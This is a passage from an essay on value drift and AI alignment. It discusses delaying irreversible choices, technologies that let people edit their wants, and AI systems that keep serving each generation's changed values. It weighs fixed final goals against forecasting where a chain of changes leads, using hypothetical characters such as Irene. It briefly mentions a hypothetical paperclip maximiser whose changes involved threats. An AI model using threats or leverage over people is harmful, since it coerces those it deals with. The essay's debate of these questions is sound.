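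It may be better to read values more than once, and to put off decisions that can't be undone. Waiting might lose very little. Christiano estimates that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value, so thirty years would lose about three parts in a hundred million. He is less sure that people will get that long, though. He imagined ten years or more of human deliberation, and later wrote that even this might be unrealistic. Delay can also do more harm in smaller decisions. For example, Ruth's strike fund is no use to anyone after the strike.

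### Values that are easy to edit

Until now, people have had some protection from this because they can't easily change what they want. Irene would gain by losing her interest in boats, but she probably couldn't lose it just by deciding to. By 2026, some writers on AI worried that drugs, gene editing, brain devices and very persuasive machines would remove this protection, since they might let people change their wants almost at will. Many people already pay for drugs that reduce their appetite. If a pill could quickly make Irene indifferent to boats, she could take it before the system decided about the lake house.

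Competition would then work much faster. Miller and colleagues mention a similar prediction that if people who can choose their DNA competed fiercely enough, those who cared only about having descendants would come to dominate.

AI systems that serve whatever people currently want could make this worse. Suppose that most people vote to become slightly less jealous, and the systems help them do it. The systems then learn and serve the new values. The changed people vote for another change, which their grandparents would have found odd, and this continues for a hundred steps. The people who take each step approve of it, but those at the end may care about nothing that those at the start would recognise as worthwhile. The paperclip maximiser came to hate paperclips in the same way, but its changes involved threats, which aren't necessary here.

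Even a very capable system that saw this coming might not refuse to help if its designers had built it to respect each generation's considered decisions, because opposing a change that nearly everyone wanted would look like disobedience. So we can't assume that a system that really served people would warn them or refuse.

Another reply is to fix people's final goals and let only their beliefs and methods change. This would suit a machine with a list of goals in its memory, but most people couldn't say which of their wants are final, and many want their values to change. A religious person may sincerely hope to love her neighbours more than she does now. Giving every past self a veto would have the same drawback, since people would have to keep satisfying the values they had as children.

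The system could take a less rigid approach and predict where a series of changes would lead before it helps with the first. The paperclip maximiser might have stayed out of the alliance, or joined on other terms, if it had foreseen the second agreement. Irene's system could tell her that people who take the pill for boats often take one for brothers next. She may want the retreat enough to take the pill anyway, but she would be deciding while she still cared about Tom.
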